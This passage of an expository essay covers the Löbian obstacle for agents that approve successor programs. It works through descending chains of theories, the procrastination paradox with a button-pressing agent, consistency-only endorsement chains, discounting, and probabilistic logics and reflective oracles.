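An agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let *T*₀ be ordinary set theory, and let each *T*ₙ₊₁ be *T*ₙ plus axioms that endorse *T*ₙ. An agent that reasons with *T*₇ can approve a successor that uses *T*₆, which can approve one that uses *T*₅. After seven rewrites, the successor uses *T*₀ and cannot justify another rewrite in this way.

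A higher starting level only allows more rewrites. Even an agent whose theory endorses all the finite levels at once has to give its first successor a particular level, such as a million, and each later successor gets a lower one. Whatever level the agent picks, a higher one would have been better, so it has no best option, like the machine that must pick a step at which to stop building.

Each successor can also prove less mathematics than the one before. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new ones after each cut. Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for whole numbers, proves for each height separately that the player eventually beats every monster of that height, whichever heads she cuts off, but it cannot prove the single statement that she wins at every height. A theory that adds to Peano arithmetic the principle that whatever it proves is true can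 prove that statement, so an agent that hands over to a successor one level down gives up results of this kind.

The method is good enough for an agent with a known last time step. An agent with seven steps left can start at *T*₇ and never run out.

### The procrastination paradox

We might look for some cleverer way to let an agent trust its equals. Fallenstein and Soares show the danger with an agent whose only goal is that someone press a certain button, no matter when. At each step, the agent can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, the same program faces the same situation at the next step. The agent reasons as follows:

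1. Suppose I leave the button alone. At the next step, my successor will either press it or leave it.

2. My successor runs the same program as I do, so it will leave the button only if it has proved that someone will press it later.

3. I trust what my successor proves. In both cases, then, someone will press the button.

4. So I can leave it alone.

Every successor reasons in the same way, so nobody ever presses the button. The wine owner who kept waiting for a better day expected each delay to improve the wine, but these agents gain nothing by waiting. Each agent leaves the button unpressed because it has a proof that someone will press it, but the proof's conclusion is false.

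The paradox disappears if there is a last step. If the hundredth agent has no successor, it can't pass the job on, so it presses the button. The 99th agent is then right to rely on it, the 98th on the 99th, and so on back to the first. Without a last step, each agent's confidence depends on the next agent's, and nothing supports the series as a whole. Descending theories also have a last step. An agent that uses *T*₇ can leave the button to a successor that uses *T*₆, but an agent that uses *T*₀ has no successor it can trust, so it has to press the button itself.

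An agent that uses ordinary set theory from the start presses the button immediately, because it cannot justify waiting. Fallenstein and Soares therefore regard the Löbian obstacle as how set theory solves the paradox. Any method of overcoming the obstacle must avoid bringing the paradox back.

### Why endless endorsement leads to a false belief

The obvious way to get an endless line of trusting agents is to number the theories upwards, so that theory 0 endorses theory 1, theory 1 endorses theory 2, and so on. Stiennon reports in *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* that exactly one sequence of theories fits this definition, although it looks circular because each theory refers to the next. However, these theories are inconsistent. Theory 0 can show that any of its own proofs becomes a proof in theory 1 if we raise all the theory numbers in it by one. Since theory 0 endorses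 theory 1, it also endorses itself, which makes it inconsistent by Löb's theorem.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff avoided the contradiction by attaching a condition to each endorsement. Theory *n* endorses theory *n* + 1 only if *n* is not the code number of a proof of a contradiction in set theory. For any particular *n*, theory *n* can confirm this condition by calculation. But it cannot prove that the condition holds for every *n*, so it can no longer raise all the numbers by one. The resulting theories are consistent if set theory is, and each one endorses the next. But they also prove that set theory is inconsistent, which almost all mathematicians believe is false.

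The button example shows why every endless chain of endorsements has this defect. Suppose agents 0, 1, 2 and so on each use the theory with their number. Agent *n* presses the button unless theory *n* proves that a later agent will press it.

1. Theory *n* proves that agent *n* + 1 will either press the button or leave it because theory *n* + 1 proves that a later agent will press it.

2. Theory *n* endorses theory *n* + 1, so it can conclude that a later agent will press the button in the second case too.

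3. Theory *n* therefore proves that some agent after agent *n* will press the button. This holds for every *n*.

4. Every agent therefore leaves the button, nobody ever presses it, and every theory in the chain has proved something false.

The argument requires that arithmetic can describe the sequence of theories, which is true of any sequence that a program can generate.

In logicians' terms, the theories have only nonstandard models. A model of a theory is a structure in which all its axioms are true. The standard model of arithmetic contains the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and nothing else. A nonstandard model also contains "numbers" larger than all of these. In such a model, the statement that someone presses the button at some step can be true even though nobody presses it at any ordinary step. The press happens at one of the additional numbers, so an agent that relies on such a theory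 is waiting for a possible press at a step that will never occur.

### Trust that can last forever

An agent may not need to trust everything that its successor proves. *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* (Fallenstein, 2013) constructs a chain in which each theory proves only that the next is consistent. Theory *n* is Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that if *n* is not the code number of a proof of a contradiction in set theory, then theory *n* + 1 is consistent. As before, theory *n* can check the condition by calculation. This time, if set theory is consistent, the theories are sound, meaning that everything they prove is true. The proof of this starts by showing that they are consistent.

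1. Suppose set theory is inconsistent, and the first proof of a contradiction has the number 3. The condition in theory 3 is then false, so theory 3 proves only what Peano arithmetic proves. Theory 2 is Peano arithmetic plus the claim that Peano arithmetic is consistent, theory 1 adds the consistency of theory 2 instead, and theory 0 adds the consistency of theory 1. Set theory proves that all of these are consistent, and the same goes for any number in place of 3. Set theory therefore proves that if set theory is inconsistent, theory 0 is consistent.

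2. Now suppose that theory 0 is inconsistent. Set theory could confirm this by checking the contradiction line by line. By step 1, it would then prove its own consistency, which by Gödel's theorem only an inconsistent theory can do.

3. So if set theory is consistent, theory 0 is too. If theory 1 were inconsistent, theory 0 could confirm that by calculation and would contradict its own claim that theory 1 is consistent. The same argument works for every later theory.

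Each theory's only axiom beyond Peano arithmetic is that the next theory is consistent if a certain condition holds. We have just shown that the next theory is consistent, so this axiom is true and each theory is sound.

If the world is computable, an agent that knows its successor's theory is consistent can trust the successor's proof of any claim that, if false, would fail at some finite time. Suppose the successor proves that the world will never be destroyed. If this were false, the world would be destroyed at some particular time, and the successor's theory could prove that by calculating what happens up to then. The theory would then prove both the claim and its opposite, so it would be inconsistent.

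Fallenstein also shows that these successors do not keep getting weaker as the descending theories do. Each theory proves slightly less than the one before, but its strength on the standard mathematical scale, which uses infinite numbers called ordinals, must stop falling after finitely many steps, because no sequence of ordinals can decrease forever.

The drawback is that each agent can approve its own successor but has no general proof that its successors will always be able to do the same. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) reports that Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay also found that such chains exist, and that Peano arithmetic can never prove, for a whole chain, that each theory proves the next one consistent.

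### How discounting makes a plan refutable

An agent with a more ordinary goal has to compare plans. Fallenstein and Soares show that if the agent discounts future rewards, "this plan is at least as good as the fallback" becomes the kind of claim that agents can trust forever. They assume that the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, that the weights of all the steps have a finite sum, and that a program can calculate the rewards, the weights and that sum exactly.

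Suppose the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. A new plan gives no reward at the first step and 1 at every later step, so it is worth 0.5. The fallback gives 0.6 at every step, so it is worth 0.6, and the claim that the new plan is at least as good is false. To refute the claim in a finite time, we assume the best case for the new plan, in which it gives 1 and the fallback gives 0 at every step we have not yet checked.

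| Steps checked | New plan so far | New plan at best | Fallback so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.525 |

After three steps, the fallback has already earned more than the new plan ever could. Any false claim of this form fails in the same way after some number of steps, because the weight of the remaining steps shrinks towards zero. An agent that uses theory *n* can therefore accept such a claim if its successor proves it in theory *n* + 1. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that this lets an agent justify an endless series of rewrites, although they do not give every detail.

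The claim that someone will eventually press the button does not have this form. If nobody has pressed it after a million steps, somebody still might, and a late press would count as much as an early one.

### Three goals

The goal best suited to an endless line of successors is to never let some quantity fall below a set level, because any failure happens at a definite time. Zimmermann, Henze and Cremers recommend such goals in *Gödel Agents in a Scalable Synchronous Agent Framework* as a way to do without a horizon. The agent scores an action by the probability that it will avoid the forbidden state forever, instead of adding up rewards. In one of their examples, an insurance company starts with a capital of 1 and receives premiums of 0.2 per unit of time. Claims arrive every two units of time on average and cost 0.2 on average. The probability that the company ever runs out of money is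 0.5 × e^(−2.5), or about 4%, so it has about a 96% chance of staying in business forever.

These goals are not continuous at infinity, since a failure at any date, however late, turns complete success into failure. Yet a best policy exists if the agent has finitely many actions and percepts at each step. As in Wyeth and Hutter's proof, we can take a sequence of policies whose chances of lasting forever approach the highest possible value and construct a limit policy from them. The limit policy's chance of surviving any finite period is at least that value, and surviving every finite period is the same as surviving forever. This argument does not work for pressing the button, because the limit policy may never press it.

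Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that such goals should complement positive goals, not replace them. A machine that only has to keep 100 units in stock has no reason to make more, except as a reserve.

Discounting is the simplest remedy when the goal is to press the button some day. If a press at step *t* is worth 0.9ᵗ, waiting makes the result worse, so no sound theory proves that waiting is at least as good as pressing immediately. Without discounting, the agent needs theories that its successors can trust about a larger class of claims. The table shows what Łełyk and Walsh report about endless chains of theories that a program can list, where each theory is right about the claims in question and proves that the next one is too. The table applies when a program can check what happens at each step.

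| Kind of claim | Example | Does such a chain exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Never | The stock never falls below 100 units | Yes |
| Some day, or again and again | Someone presses the button | Yes |
| From some day on, forever | After some day, the stock never falls again | No |

The second row does not conflict with the paradox. In such a chain, an agent that has proved that someone will press the button is right. If every agent left the button because of such a proof, they would all be wrong, so at least one agent must fail to find a proof and press the button itself. This is possible because an actual agent searches for a proof for only a limited time. The agents in the argument about endless endorsement instead acted on whether a proof of any length existed. For them, "agent 12 presses the button" means that no search would ever find a proof, so "some agent presses the button" belongs in the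 third row.

An endless line of successors with time limits can therefore be relied on to press the button, but the press may come extremely late.

The goal of making as many units as possible is the hardest to handle, because the method for comparing plans needs an upper limit on what a plan can still achieve, and the doubling machine has no such limit. A plan that has produced nothing after 100 steps could produce 2¹⁰⁰ units at the next, so no finite record can rule out that it is at least as good as the fallback. Discounting restores the limit only if the discount factor is below 1/2, but then the machine has no reason to build the successors it could now trust.

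The machine can also use a claim from the second row, such as that for every number *N*, its successors will some day have made *N* units. If this is true, production never stops for good. But the claim is true both of a line of successors that makes one unit per century and of one that doubles its output every step, so it does not help the machine choose between them.

### Probabilities instead of proofs

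Agents that rely on probabilities avoid part of the problem. Demski and colleagues base their theorems about updateless agents on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. But the procrastination paradox requires only that an agent trust its successor's reasoning enough. In 2013 Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed a way around the Löbian obstacle, a logic that assigns probabilities to statements, including statements about those probabilities. Fallenstein and Soares report that the paradox recurs in this logic in almost the same form.

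A logic of this kind can give probability 1 to someone pressing the button some day, but probability 0 to a press by step 10, by step 1,000 or by any other step. Ordinary probability theory forbids this, because the probabilities of the first press coming at each step must add up to the probability that anyone ever presses. An agent that follows the ordinary rule can learn from its own delays. Suppose it starts with a probability of 1/2 that nobody will ever press the button, 1/4 that the first press comes at step 1, 1/8 that it comes at step 2, and so on. After ten steps without a press, the probability that one is still to come is 1 in 1,025. The agent no longer has any reason to rely on its successors, so it presses the button.

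This protection fails if the agent is certain from the start that someone will press the button, since delay can't then lower the probability. Agents with a reflective oracle may be in this position. Suppose each agent must press the button if the oracle gives a probability below 1 that a later agent will press it, and may otherwise do anything. If the oracle gave a probability below 1 that anyone from agent 5 onwards presses, the probability for agent 6 onwards would also be below 1. Agent 5 would then have to press, which would make the first probability 1. The oracle must therefore always give a probability of 1, which leaves every agent free to do nothing. The oracle's answers remain consistent with one another even if no agent ever presses.

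A proposed remedy is to allow only utility functions that are continuous at infinity. Researchers conjecture, but have not proved, that agents with a reflective oracle would then choose well. Discounting shows why this is plausible. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that could get 1 by pressing now would wait only if it expected its successor to achieve at least 1/0.9, or about 1.11. But no agent can achieve more than 1, measured from its own time step, so false confidence can no longer pass from one agent to the next.

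In practice, waiting almost always has a downside. A machine with a 1% chance of breaking down at each step loses 1% of its chance of success each time it puts off pressing the button. So some people find it hard to take the paradox seriously, especially since many methods of reasoning fail on infinite problems. The usual reply is that anyone can see that somebody has to press the button at some step, so a formal theory that misses this leaves out part of how we reason, and we can't be sure that the omission is harmless elsewhere.

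Continuity is also a substantial assumption about what is worth wanting. It implies that a wonderful civilisation that eventually died out would be almost as good as one that never ended, provided it lasted long enough. Anyone who thinks that no finite future comes close to an endless one has to reject continuity, and needs another reason to trust an endless line of successors.
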